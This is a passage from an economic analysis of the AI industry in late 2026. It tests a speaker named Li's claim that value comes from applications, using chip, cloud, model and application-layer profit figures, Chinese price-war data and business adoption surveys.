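|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November | 25,372 | 7,569 | Cailian Press |
| 10 November | 25,066 | 7,521 | Eastmoney |
| 20 November | 22,618 | 6,910 | Xinhua |
| 1 December | 24,800 | 7,404 | Xinhua |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 7,297 | Xinhua |

The Nasdaq lost about 5 per cent over the whole month, a modest drop for an index with so many AI companies. Shares in chipmakers and in the companies that rent out their chips fell much further.

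Some investors were moving money up Li's four layers, towards applications. In China, an index of AI application shares had risen nearly 8 per cent by 9 November and an index of media companies more than 13 per cent, while hardware shares fell. Su Qihan, a fund manager at Hua An, told Securities Times that the cost of running models had dropped and that companies could now build AI into their operations rather than just demonstrate it. Su said value is realised in applications, which is almost exactly Li's view. A week before Li's speech, Yu Dawei (2026), in *AI硬件被血洗，AI应用涨疯了*, advised readers to ask whose AI makes money for other people instead of who owns the most GPUs.

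American software shares also held up better than chip shares in November. Cailian Press' *美股AI风向变了* (2026) attributes this to investors worrying less that AI would replace software companies' products. They had sold the shares early in the year over that fear, but later decided that companies with many existing customers and their own data were safer than they had thought. This explanation has less to do with Li's argument, because a company can survive AI without making money from it. Both groups of shares were still slightly down for the year, so software's lead over chips was small.

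### The case for and against a bubble

In October 2025, about a year before Li's speech, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that AI companies' share prices looked stretched. The same month, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the AI boom to the dot-com boom and said it could end in a similar bust. But he doubted that a bust would cause a financial crisis, because companies were mostly paying for the investment with their own cash. The AI boom was also smaller, he said, with investment up by less than 0.4 per cent of American GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2 per cent during the dot-com boom between 1995 and 2000.

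Gourinchas's reassurance was weaker by November 2026, when much of the worry was about debt. On 5 November, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt against default cost a record $1.27 million a year, according to figures in The Straits Times. If lenders recover 40 per cent of their money after a default, that price implies about a one-in-five chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because insurers also charge for taking the risk. Still, lenders clearly doubted that CoreWeave, one of the best-known companies renting out AI chips, could repay. Liu and Lin nevertheless judged in December that the overall financial risk was controllable.

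American ten-year government bonds were paying about 5 per cent, and investors expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise rates in December. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits and make data centres more expensive to finance, so they could explain part of the fall in AI shares even if AI's prospects had not changed. They also increase the revenue AI spending must generate to be worthwhile. In the example above, a required return of 15 per cent would raise that revenue from $44 billion to about $50 billion a year.

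The best evidence against overbuilding is that computing power is scarce. According to The Paper, Li said that it was tight worldwide and that rental prices were rising. Unused fibre was the clearest sign of the telecom glut, and AI has nothing comparable so far. Still, heavy use of chips does not prove that users are benefiting, since a model company can fill a data centre with work paid for by its own investors. Scarcity shows that there is not too much equipment for today's demand, but Li questions whether that demand will last.

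The day before Li's warning, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh took no side, saying that the bank's staff were modelling three ways AI could affect the economy: a productivity boom, rising unemployment, and a disappointing payoff that drags down share prices, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026). The third is close to what Li fears. But even a productivity boom would not guarantee good returns for investors, as the delivery companies illustrate.

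By early December the discussion had moved close to Li's question. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) described the main concern as whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment. Zhou Jianjun (2026), in *全球股市反弹，难掩AI投资焦虑*, argued that investors now wanted AI companies to compete on efficiency and profit instead of size and spending. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Ted Parkhill, who runs the investment firm Incline, said he had no doubt that AI would transform the world in the long run, but that this "doesn't mean every AI-related stock is currently priced appropriately".

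Parkhill's position is the most defensible of these. It fits what happened with railways and fibre, and it does not depend on knowing how much AI's customers will gain. The case for a bubble in chip and data-centre shares was fairly strong in November 2026, because their owners needed revenue to grow very fast and had only a few years to collect it. The case that customers would stop paying was much weaker, because it depends on how much those customers gain, which share prices are a poor guide to.

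## The four layers of the AI industry and who earns the money

Users pay for applications, and that money passes down through Li's four layers, with each layer keeping what is left after its costs. In late 2026 chipmakers were keeping most of the profit. Li's premise that the value of AI comes from applications can still be true, but only if "value" means benefit to users rather than profit for suppliers.

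### Chips

Nvidia designs AI chips and sells them, often built into complete servers, to companies that run data centres. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the chips, and SK hynix of South Korea supplies much of the memory. AMD is Nvidia's main American competitor, and Google designs its own chips. In China, Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlun unit make alternatives to the Nvidia chips that American export controls keep out.

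Hours after Li spoke, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its operating profit (profit before interest and tax) was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue, and its net income was $65.3 billion. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion. Of that, $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds and other businesses, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

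Li said that competition is fiercest below the application layer, a description that fits models much better than chips. Fierce competition normally pushes prices down towards costs, but Nvidia sells its products for about four times what they cost to make. SK hynix, one of its suppliers, had an operating margin of 76 per cent, according to *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing.

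Nvidia's profits are not safe, however. Its supply commitments (promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity) rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter. That total is roughly 13 times the cost of making the goods it sold in that time, which was about $29 billion. Nvidia will need all of those parts if sales keep growing quickly, but in a slump it would have to pay for many that it could not use.

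### Cloud infrastructure

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour or under multi-year contracts. Many also run models for customers and charge by the token. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest in the United States, and CoreWeave and Nebius specialise in AI chips. Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu compete in China.

This layer does most of the spending. According to Wing, the four biggest American spenders planned nearly $740 billion of capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived equipment such as chips and data centres) for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. Chinese companies spend far less. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Tencent's capital expenditure was 76.8 billion yuan, about $11 billion, in 2024. Both companies have probably raised their spending since, but the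 four American companies plan to spend an average of about $185 billion each in 2026, roughly ten times Alibaba's planned yearly average.

Profits in this layer depend heavily on size and on the cost of borrowing. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $11.4 billion on revenue of $33 billion, though much of that revenue had nothing to do with AI. CoreWeave made an operating profit of $52 million in the same quarter but owed $311 million in interest, so it lost money overall.

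Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, an investor's guide to the industry, explains that a cloud company profits from AI only if the cash it makes from selling tokens exceeds depreciation, the value its equipment loses as it ages. Depreciation hardly changes with the rental price, so small changes in price have large effects on profit. If a chip costs its owner $4 an hour, including depreciation, and rents for $5, a 20 per cent fall in the rent eliminates the profit.

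### Models

Model companies sell subscriptions to people and businesses, and tokens to developers through an API, which lets one program use another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Baidu.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which reports on the company's securities filing. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit in the second quarter, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. So money that could have been profit for the model layer went to the cloud layer. Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible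 notes, so it is a poor measure of how the business performed.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's lead in revenue is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full and OpenAI usually does not.

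| Company and layer | Quarter | Revenue | Operating profit | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chips) | to October 2026 | $115.8bn | $77.5bn | 67 cents |
| Amazon's cloud business | Q3 2025 | $33.0bn | $11.4bn | 35 cents |
| CoreWeave (cloud) | Q3 2025 | $1.4bn | $0.05bn | 4 cents |
| Anthropic (models) | Q3 2026 | $17bn | −$0.6bn | −3 cents |
| OpenAI (models) | Q3 2026 | $10bn | −$10.9bn (adjusted) | −$1.09 |

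Some analysts think profit is already moving from chips to models. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* argued in May 2026 that infrastructure had captured all the value from 2023 to 2025 and that model companies were now taking over. Patel and colleagues cited Anthropic's gross margin on inference (running a finished model to answer requests), which had risen from 38 to 70 per cent in a few months. They argued that Nvidia and TSMC had not raised their prices to match, partly to avoid attention from competition authorities. Qiu, in *The Year the Commodity Layer Ate the Stack*, used the same figures to attack the view, close to Li's own, that models would become cheap and interchangeable while applications made the money.

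The autumn results support only part of this argument. Nvidia's gross margin hardly moved, as expected if it had not raised its prices. But Anthropic's high inference margin did not produce an operating profit, because inference margins exclude salaries and the cost of training the next model. A company with a 70 per cent inference margin keeps $7 of every $10 in revenue after running its models, but loses $1 if it then spends $8 on research and staff.

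A model company can report a loss even if each of its models makes money. Suppose it spends $1 billion training a model that brings in $2 billion the next year, after running costs. If it spends $4 billion that year on a successor, it reports a loss of $2 billion, even though the first model earned twice what it cost to train. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic seem to think their models are profitable. But each model has to sell for long enough before a competitor's replaces it, which is much harder when new models appear every few weeks.

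The margin can also depend heavily on a judgement about whether to count the computing that serves free users as a cost of running the model or as marketing. Sevilla and colleagues later raised their estimate of OpenAI's inference costs, and lowered their estimate of its marketing costs by removing this computing.

### Applications

Application companies sell software that does a particular job, such as reviewing contracts, answering customers' calls or writing code. They include start-ups such as Harvey, which serves lawyers, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as well as Microsoft and Kingsoft, which add AI features to their office software.

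Nobody publishes accounts for the whole application layer, so its revenue can only be estimated. DVC, a venture capital investor, puts it at about $60 billion a year, of which about $35 billion is spent on computing. Most of the revenue goes to companies that also make models. Excluding OpenAI, Anthropic and three makers of AI music, video and voices, DVC estimates only $5 billion to $8 billion. Nvidia's net income in a single quarter exceeded DVC's estimate of the whole layer's annual revenue.

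According to DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, the research group Exponential View estimates that customers paid about $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, twice DVC's yearly rate. The two estimates probably cover different products and dates. Companies spent about $100 billion on hardware in the same quarter, more than three times even the higher estimate.

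Both estimates miss some of what AI earns. Meta and Google use AI chips to choose which advertisements people see, and count the proceeds as advertising revenue. A bank that uses AI to catch fraud reduces its losses but records no AI revenue. The application layer is therefore larger than sales of AI products suggest, though nobody knows by how much.

### Creating value and capturing it

If a customer would pay up to W for a product that costs C to supply and sells at price P, the product creates value of W − C. The customer keeps W − P of that value, and the seller keeps P − C as profit.

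AI has several sellers in a chain. Suppose a tool for reviewing contracts saves a law firm $100 of its lawyers' time, and the firm pays $40 for it. The payment might then pass through the industry like this:

| Layer | Receives | Pays the layer below | Other costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | $40 | $20 | $17 | $3 |
| Model | $20 | $14 | $7 | −$1 |
| Cloud | $14 | $9 | $3 | $2 |
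| Chips | $9 | none | $3 | $6 |

The chips are worth nothing to the law firm without the application, so in one sense the application "releases" all the value, as Li said. But the chipmaker earns $6 of the suppliers' $10 total profit, and the application company earns $3. The law firm gains the most, at $60.

Li's premise is almost self-evident as a claim about where the benefit arises, but it was false in 2026 as a claim about who makes the profit. Reuters' wording, that value needs to be "captured" at the application layer, most plausibly describes what Li wants to happen.

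AI can avoid a bubble even if applications do not earn the most profit. In the example, every supplier could keep operating this way indefinitely if the model company cut its costs by a dollar or two and the law firm kept paying.

In a settled industry, chipmakers can't receive more revenue than application companies, because their money comes out of application sales. But Apoorv Agrawal, a partner at the investment firm Altimeter Capital, found that chips took 83 per cent of generative AI's revenue and 87 per cent of its gross profit in 2024, according to *The AI Stack Isn't Flipping*. Chip sales could be that high only because the buyers were using money from investors, lenders or their other businesses. Some of this is normal, since any new industry has to buy equipment before it can sell anything. But it can't last, so Li is right to want an inverted pyramid for revenue.

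AI revenue had grown from $90 billion to $435 billion by 2026, and chips still took most of the profit, according to *AI Supercycle Economics Part 1*, an account of Agrawal's lectures by Fighter's World. These totals count some money more than once. In the law firm example, the four layers' revenues add up to $83, although the only customer paid $40.

Agrawal told The Stanford Review that he expects more of the value to go to the layers above chips. He has invested in both OpenAI and Glean, which sells an AI search tool to companies, so he would gain from that shift. DVC goes further, claiming that applications captured most of the value in every earlier wave of computing. That claim is too broad, because Intel, which made chips, and Microsoft, which made the operating system that other companies' programs ran on, were among the most profitable companies of the personal computer era.

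A company keeps more profit when its customers cannot easily replace it. Data-centre owners have few alternatives to Nvidia, whereas a law firm can choose among many contract tools. An application company can make itself harder to replace by holding its customers' records or becoming part of their daily routine. It also gains when its own suppliers are easy to replace. In the example, if competition cut the model's price from $20 to $10, the application company's profit would rise from $3 to $13 until competing tools forced it to cut its own price.

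### Companies that sell more than one layer

One way to estimate the application layer's share of a coding agent's revenue is to subtract the API price of the tokens a subscriber uses from the price of the subscription. If a subscriber pays $200 a month and uses $150 worth of tokens, that share is $50.

By that method, the application appears to lose $100 on a heavy user who uses $300 worth of tokens. But the tokens cost the model company much less to supply. If its margin on them is 70 per cent, they cost it $90 and it makes $110 on the subscriber. An independent company selling the same product at the same price would pay the full $300 for its tokens and really lose $100.

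Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have a large cost advantage over application companies that buy their models. This seriously weakens Li's view that the best opportunities are in applications, at least if he means independent companies. Those companies can protect themselves by switching to cheaper open models or training their own, so they have a strong interest in competition among model-makers.

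Alibaba works in all four layers. It designs chips, runs a cloud and develops the Qwen models, which it also uses in its own applications, including the coding tool Qoder. It can afford to sell tokens at cost if doing so fills its data centres or attracts people to its applications. Moonshot AI has no large cloud business, so it has to recover its costs from its model.

Even Nvidia is moving up the layers. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, according to secwatch.observer. Cheap, plentiful models should be good for a chipmaker because they all need chips to run.

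### The price war in Chinese models

Li's description of fierce competition fits Chinese models well. Alibaba and Tencent both released cheaper models on 16 November, the day before he spoke.

Alibaba's new flagship, Qwen4-Max, costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. That is 25 per cent less than its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, according to EconoTimes' *Qwen4-Max Pricing in Singapore Undercuts Qwen3.8-Max by 25%* (2026). On Alibaba's own test of office work, the average cost of a task fell by 62 per cent, from $4.43 to $1.67. The lower price explains only part of that drop, so the model must also use about half as many tokens per task. In yuan, the saving was 58 per cent, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window*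 (2026).

These savings are good for customers, but Alibaba now needs to sell about 2.7 times as many tasks to earn the same revenue.

Tencent's Hy4 flash, a smaller model for everyday jobs such as research and spreadsheets, is far cheaper, at $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.281 per million output tokens. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash, cutting AI task costs by 95%* (2026) reported that it cost one-twentieth as much per task as Tencent's full Hy4 model in the company's own tests, partly because it uses only 12 billion of its 224 billion weights at each step. Tencent was offering it to developers at half the list price, and free until the end of November to users of its WorkBuddy application.

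Tencent (2026) had announced Hy4 itself only 12 days earlier. According to TMTPost's *腾讯混元发布Hy4 flash，单任务成本降至Hy4二十分之一*, Hy4 flash also did tasks for an eighth of the cost of V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek had launched in September. Two months is very little time to recover the cost of developing a model before a competitor undercuts it.

Open weights increase competition. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can run the model and sell its tokens, so the price tends to fall towards the cost of the computing. The developer earns nothing from tokens that other companies sell unless its licence requires them to pay. Tencent plans to publish the weights of Hy4 flash. Alibaba published the weights of earlier Qwen flagships, but it is withholding those of Qwen4-Max and will publish only smaller Qwen4 models. It may have concluded that it can't earn enough from its best model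 if it gives the model away.

Customers also have good reason to switch between models, because none is best at everything. According to Alibaba's own figures, which Stan reports, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on one coding test, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but only 48.5 on another, where Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2.

Prices have been falling everywhere. Wing calculates that the cost of matching GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens in three years. Model companies can withstand price cuts if use grows faster than prices fall, and Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold during a year of such cuts. But Anthropic has some of the strongest models. A company with average models has to match each price cut without the same growth in demand.

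### The shortage of computing power

In the week of Li's speech, computing power was so scarce that suppliers turned users away or charged more. This shortage is the strongest evidence against his warning. DeepSeek had begun to limit free use of its chatbot, blaming "insufficient computing power", Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reported. Some users reached their daily limit in under two hours.

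Developers were also using DeepSeek's models far more. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, V4.1 Flash processed 59.2 trillion tokens in the week to 15 November, more than any other model. Two months earlier it had processed 15.8 trillion a week, according to Liu Xiaojie's *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026).

The limits on DeepSeek's chatbot are weak evidence that people will pay for AI, because the chatbot is free and has no paid plan, and people use more of a free product than they would buy. Some people said they would gladly pay, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that the company's goal is artificial general intelligence and that some of today's business opportunities are mere "sesame seeds". The growth on OpenRouter is better evidence, although developers may have moved to V4.1 Flash from other models.

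Rising rental prices for chips are even better evidence, because customers are paying them. Nebius raised its hourly prices for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026). Nvidia said on its earnings call that rents were up across its last two generations of chips and that customers were renewing contracts for the older one at twice the original price, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026). That article is a machine-written summary that may contain errors, and Nvidia has an interest in reporting strong demand.

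Rents can rise while tokens get cheaper. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the cost of tokens had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May, encouraging people to use more of them, according to DoNews. After a fall of that size, customers get about two and a half times as many tokens for the same money.

Rising chip rents and falling task prices are hard on model companies that rent their chips. If rents rise by 20 per cent while the price of a task falls by 62 per cent, as Alibaba's did, a company has to get 3.2 times as many tasks out of each chip to keep the same margin. Even if it halves the tokens per task, each chip must process tokens about 60 per cent faster. A company that can't manage this will lose money even during a boom.

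Investors, however, pay for part of this demand. Payments from customers covered only about 48 per cent of OpenAI's spending in the third quarter. AI companies also use a lot of computing power to train models they are not yet selling.

In China, the shortage is partly due to US export controls. Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre chips there in its forecast, and Caixin reported on the morning of Li's speech that the United States had restricted exports of AI chips to South-East Asia and Brazil as well. Chinese companies had rented computing power in South-East Asia to get round the earlier controls. Export controls can cause a shortage even when demand is quite modest.

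Shortages can also make demand look higher than it is. A cloud company that needs 10,000 chips and expects to receive only half of its order has a reason to order 20,000. When supply improves, it cancels the extra orders, and the apparent demand falls.

By late November there were signs that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers in the preceding weeks. The new export rules may have contributed by stranding servers meant for foreign buyers. Rents were mixed, however. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that in the week to 28 November, the rent for Nvidia's B300 chip fell 5.7 per cent to $10.85 an hour, while the rent for the slightly less powerful B200 rose 4.7 per cent to $9.52. It also reported increases for two older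 chips. The shortage was clearly less general than it had seemed two weeks earlier, though there was not yet a glut.

Even a lasting shortage would not show whether customers profit. If the contract tool saved the law firm only $30 of its lawyers' time instead of $100, the firm would lose $10, but the loss would appear only in its own accounts. Until the firm cancelled, every supplier would receive the same revenue as before, and the chips would be just as busy and scarce.

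## Whether companies use AI as expected and earn more from it

In Shenzhen, Li claimed that AI is spreading into companies' work more slowly than expected and that most companies that buy it do not earn more from it. The first claim is doubtful for the United States, where companies have taken up AI about as fast as they planned. International surveys support the second claim fairly well, though very little of that support comes from company accounts.

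### Whose expectations?

Companies' own plans are the easiest to check of the expectations Li might have had in mind. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to in six months' time. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9 per cent planned at the beginning of 2025 to use it within six months, and actual use was in line with those plans by the end of June. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 per cent of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and 20 to 23 per cent expected to within six months. By late 2026 about a quarter were using it.

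American companies have therefore met or slightly exceeded their plans to use AI. Such plans are easy to meet, since a company that expects to use AI within six months has probably already chosen a product.

The long-run trend is harder to judge because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. The share that did rose from 4.6 per cent at the start of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. The new question covers any business function, so a bakery that uses AI only to answer emails now counts. By the end of 2025 the share was about 18 per cent, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Much of the rise from 10 per cent must come from the new wording.

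Large companies are more likely to use AI, so the share of businesses that use it understates the share of employees who work for one that does. Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) reports that weighting each business by its number of employees raises the American figure to 32 per cent. Allen reports that 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it every day. Li's complaint makes more sense as a remark about how deeply companies use AI than about how many use it.

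In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published an "AI Plus" plan that aims for the "penetration rate" of intelligent devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It is not clear what that rate measures. If phones with AI features count, China could meet the targets without any company changing how it works.

The nearest available figure is for individuals. China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population, according to official internet statistics. The share had passed 50 per cent by the autumn of 2026, according to DoNews' *前三季度我国数字产业收入32.41万亿元，AI应用普及率超50%* (2026), a machine-written brief on official data. At that pace, it would reach about 64 per cent at the end of 2027. That would miss a 70 per cent target, if this were the right measure, but the growth would still be very fast for a new technology.

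A separate plan for factories, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), has targets that are easier to count. The industry ministry and seven other government bodies want 1,000 advanced industrial agents and 100 high-quality industrial data sets by 2027. Economic Daily's *放大“人工智能+制造”加速器作用* (2026) reports that by October 2026 China had more than 500 such data sets but had brought only a little over 100 industrial agents into wider use. If the definitions match, China has five times its target for data sets and about a tenth of its target for agents. Agents are closest to Li's application layer, so this shortfall is better evidence for his complaint than the American figures are.

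Investors have the most demanding expectations. If AI investment is doubling every year, as Li guessed, every company could adopt AI as fast as it planned and adoption would still be far too slow to pay for the data centres. This is the most charitable reading of his claim, but it makes the claim about how fast suppliers are building, and customers may not be slow to adopt AI at all.

### Ten per cent of Chinese firms, or 95 per cent

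Estimates of how many Chinese companies use AI range from about 10 per cent to nearly 95 per cent. The Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business surveys more than 2,000 industrial firms every quarter. It found that 10.4 per cent used AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 10.0 per cent in the first, according to The Paper's *告别“硬件囤积”，深扎“系统集成”* (2026). Economic Daily reports that more than a third of larger manufacturers use AI in "key scenarios". Suo Hanxue's *2026企业AI应用调查显示* (2026) reports that nearly 95 per cent of the employers surveyed by the recruitment company 51job had introduced AI.

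The business school looks for spending on AI, so it would not count a factory whose engineers use a free chatbot. That factory could still truthfully tell 51job that it had "introduced" AI. The companies that answer the recruiter's questionnaire also probably include many offices, where AI is easier to use than in a chemical plant. The business school's figure is the most relevant to Li's argument, because only paying customers can support the lower layers.

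The business school's results also show a widening gap between large and small firms.

| Size of firm, by revenue | Using AI, first quarter of 2026 | Using AI, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 15.5% | 19.0% |
| Medium | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Small | 5.4% | 3.4% |

Of the 1,809 firms that did not use AI, 77.2 per cent said it did not suit their business, 14.3 per cent cited immature technology and 8.3 per cent cited high cost. Cheaper tokens would therefore persuade few of these firms to adopt AI. They may be wrong about AI, and Li would presumably say that nobody has yet found the right use for them. But some may be right, and those firms would have no reason to adopt it later.

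### What token counts measure

Measured in tokens, AI use in China has grown rapidly. According to official figures, consumption rose 300-fold, from about 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 to more than 30 trillion by the middle of 2025. The market research firm IDC estimates that consumption in the first half of 2026 was 432.5 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to *AI业务收入占比又过半，百度押注智能组织的深层逻辑* (2026), a sponsored article on Caixin's website that uses data from Baidu.

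A token count includes everything that models read and write, whether or not it is useful. If one agent writes a report in one attempt using 200,000 tokens, and another takes ten attempts and 2 million tokens to write the same report, the second adds ten times as much to the national total and costs its owner ten times as much. A company that switches to a more efficient model can also halve its token count while doing the same work.

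Five days before his speech in Shenzhen, Li said many managers were troubled by the question of why they spend more and more on tokens while revenue and profit stay flat. The sponsored article adds that some companies that once bought tokens enthusiastically have begun to tighten their budgets.

Customers' spending is a better guide to AI's usefulness than their token use, because companies have some reason to stop paying for a useless product. By IDC's figures, revenue from selling access to models in China rose 889.4 per cent to 10.63 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) in the first half of 2026. Revenue grew to 9.9 times its earlier level while token use grew to 5.3 times its earlier level, so revenue per token rose 86 per cent despite a price war. This is probably because customers changed what they buy. Video generation now makes up about a third of the revenue, and companies may also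 be choosing more capable models. Still, these payments are a cost to customers and don't prove that they benefit, since the managers who were puzzled by their bills also chose to pay them.

### What managers report about profit

Li's claim about earnings closely matches the findings of a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Of those who used AI in their own work, 80 per cent said it made them more productive. Only 37 per cent of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit.

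That 37 per cent was about the same as in 2025, although the share of organisations rolling AI out widely had risen from 38 to 44 per cent. The lack of growth is more worrying for AI's suppliers than the level itself, because the 37 per cent figure should have begun to rise if profits followed wider use after a short delay. But one year may be too short to tell, especially for companies that started their rollouts in the past few months.

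The result also depends on how large a gain has to be to count. In China Daily's *Closer cooperation to unlock AI's potential* (2026), Li says many companies have yet to see "significant improvements in revenue and profits". Only 6 per cent of respondents to McKinsey's survey attributed at least 5 per cent of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. By that standard, his claim holds for roughly 94 per cent of the organisations surveyed, compared with 63 per cent if any profit from AI is enough.

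Some of the managers who reported no effect on profit may be mistaken, because small gains are easy to miss. Among respondents whose organisations used AI to manage supply chains, 41 per cent said it had cut costs there, but for most the saving was 10 per cent or less. In marketing and sales, 37 per cent reported higher revenue, usually by no more than 5 per cent. If a department accounts for 5 per cent of a company's costs and cuts its own costs by 10 per cent, the company's total costs fall by only 0.5 per cent, which a rise in wages or energy prices could easily hide.

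The survey's weaknesses could bias its results in either direction. Respondents had to guess what their organisation would have earned without AI, and a manager who championed an AI project has a reason to overstate its benefit. Large companies are heavily over-represented, with 36 per cent of respondents working for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that used AI, compared with about a quarter of American businesses in the Census Bureau's survey. McKinsey also sells advice on how to profit from AI, so it benefits when companies' results fall short of AI's promise.

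About a fifth of respondents said that running costs, including tokens, had limited their organisation's use of AI. Yet 60 per cent expected their organisation to invest more in the coming year. Michael Chui, a co-author of the survey, says companies increasingly treat chatbots as a necessary cost of doing business, like office software. The delivery companies in the earlier example likewise could not cancel AI, although it no longer raised their profits. Managers who think this way will keep paying, which makes Li's claim weaker evidence of a bubble.

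A few companies may also gain enough to pay for much of the industry. PwC's *普华永道全球人工智能效能研究中国报告* (2026) found that, of 1,217 companies studied worldwide, 20 per cent received 74 per cent of the financial gains from AI. On average, companies in that group gained about 11 times as much as the others.

### The claim that 95 per cent of pilots failed

Before 2026 the best-known evidence for disappointing returns was *The GenAI Divide*, a report that MIT's NANDA project released in the summer of 2025. It claimed that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Many newspapers reported the figure as a failure rate for pilots, and the news unsettled technology shares that August.

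The researchers had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. The 95 per cent figure referred to AI tools made for a specific task. About 60 per cent of organisations had looked into such tools, 20 per cent had run a pilot, and 5 per cent had put one into use with a clear benefit. The headline figure therefore included organisations that never ran a pilot as failures. About a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. The report also found that about 40 per cent of organisations used general-purpose chatbots successfully. It recommended technology for connecting AI agents as part of the solution, and NANDA develops such technology.

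Other failure rates from that period also need careful reading. A 2025 S&P Global survey of 1,000 medium-sized and large companies in North America and Europe found that 42 per cent had abandoned most of their AI projects that year, up from 17 per cent a year earlier, according to Accenture's *Stop Piling Up Models Start Building AI Systems*. This is a much better sample than MIT's, but abandoning a cheap experiment that doesn't work is often sensible. Accenture also credits the research organisation RAND with finding that more than 80 per cent of AI projects fail, but RAND's 2024 report took that figure from earlier estimates. For the report, RAND interviewed 65 practitioners about the causes of failure.

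None of this is good evidence about companies in late 2026, which have far more capable models and two more years of experience.

### Chinese factories that use AI

The best recurring evidence from China is more favourable to AI than McKinsey's, though it does not measure profit. In the second quarter of 2026, 88.4 per cent of the AI users that answered the business school's question about results said that AI had improved their operations, but the share reporting a marked improvement fell from 41.7 to 37.5 per cent. In November the third instalment in the series, Li Xuenan and Wang Xiaolong (2026), described the same trend in its title, *AI投入扩大，正反馈却在下降* ("Spending on AI is growing, but positive feedback is declining").

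The second-quarter fall could easily be due to chance. If 1,809 firms did not use AI and the adoption rate was 10.4 per cent, only about 210 firms did use it. For two separate samples of about 210 firms, the margin of error on the change is more than nine percentage points, over twice the fall. A decline that continued into the third quarter is less likely to be due to chance, but it would still be from a high level.

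The Paper offers a benign explanation, which is that firms were moving from buying equipment such as sensors to building their own AI systems, which take longer to show results. Among large firms that used AI, the share spending between 1 million and 5 million yuan rose from 17.0 to 38.5 per cent in one quarter. Of all firms using AI, 92.5 per cent planned to keep spending in the next quarter.

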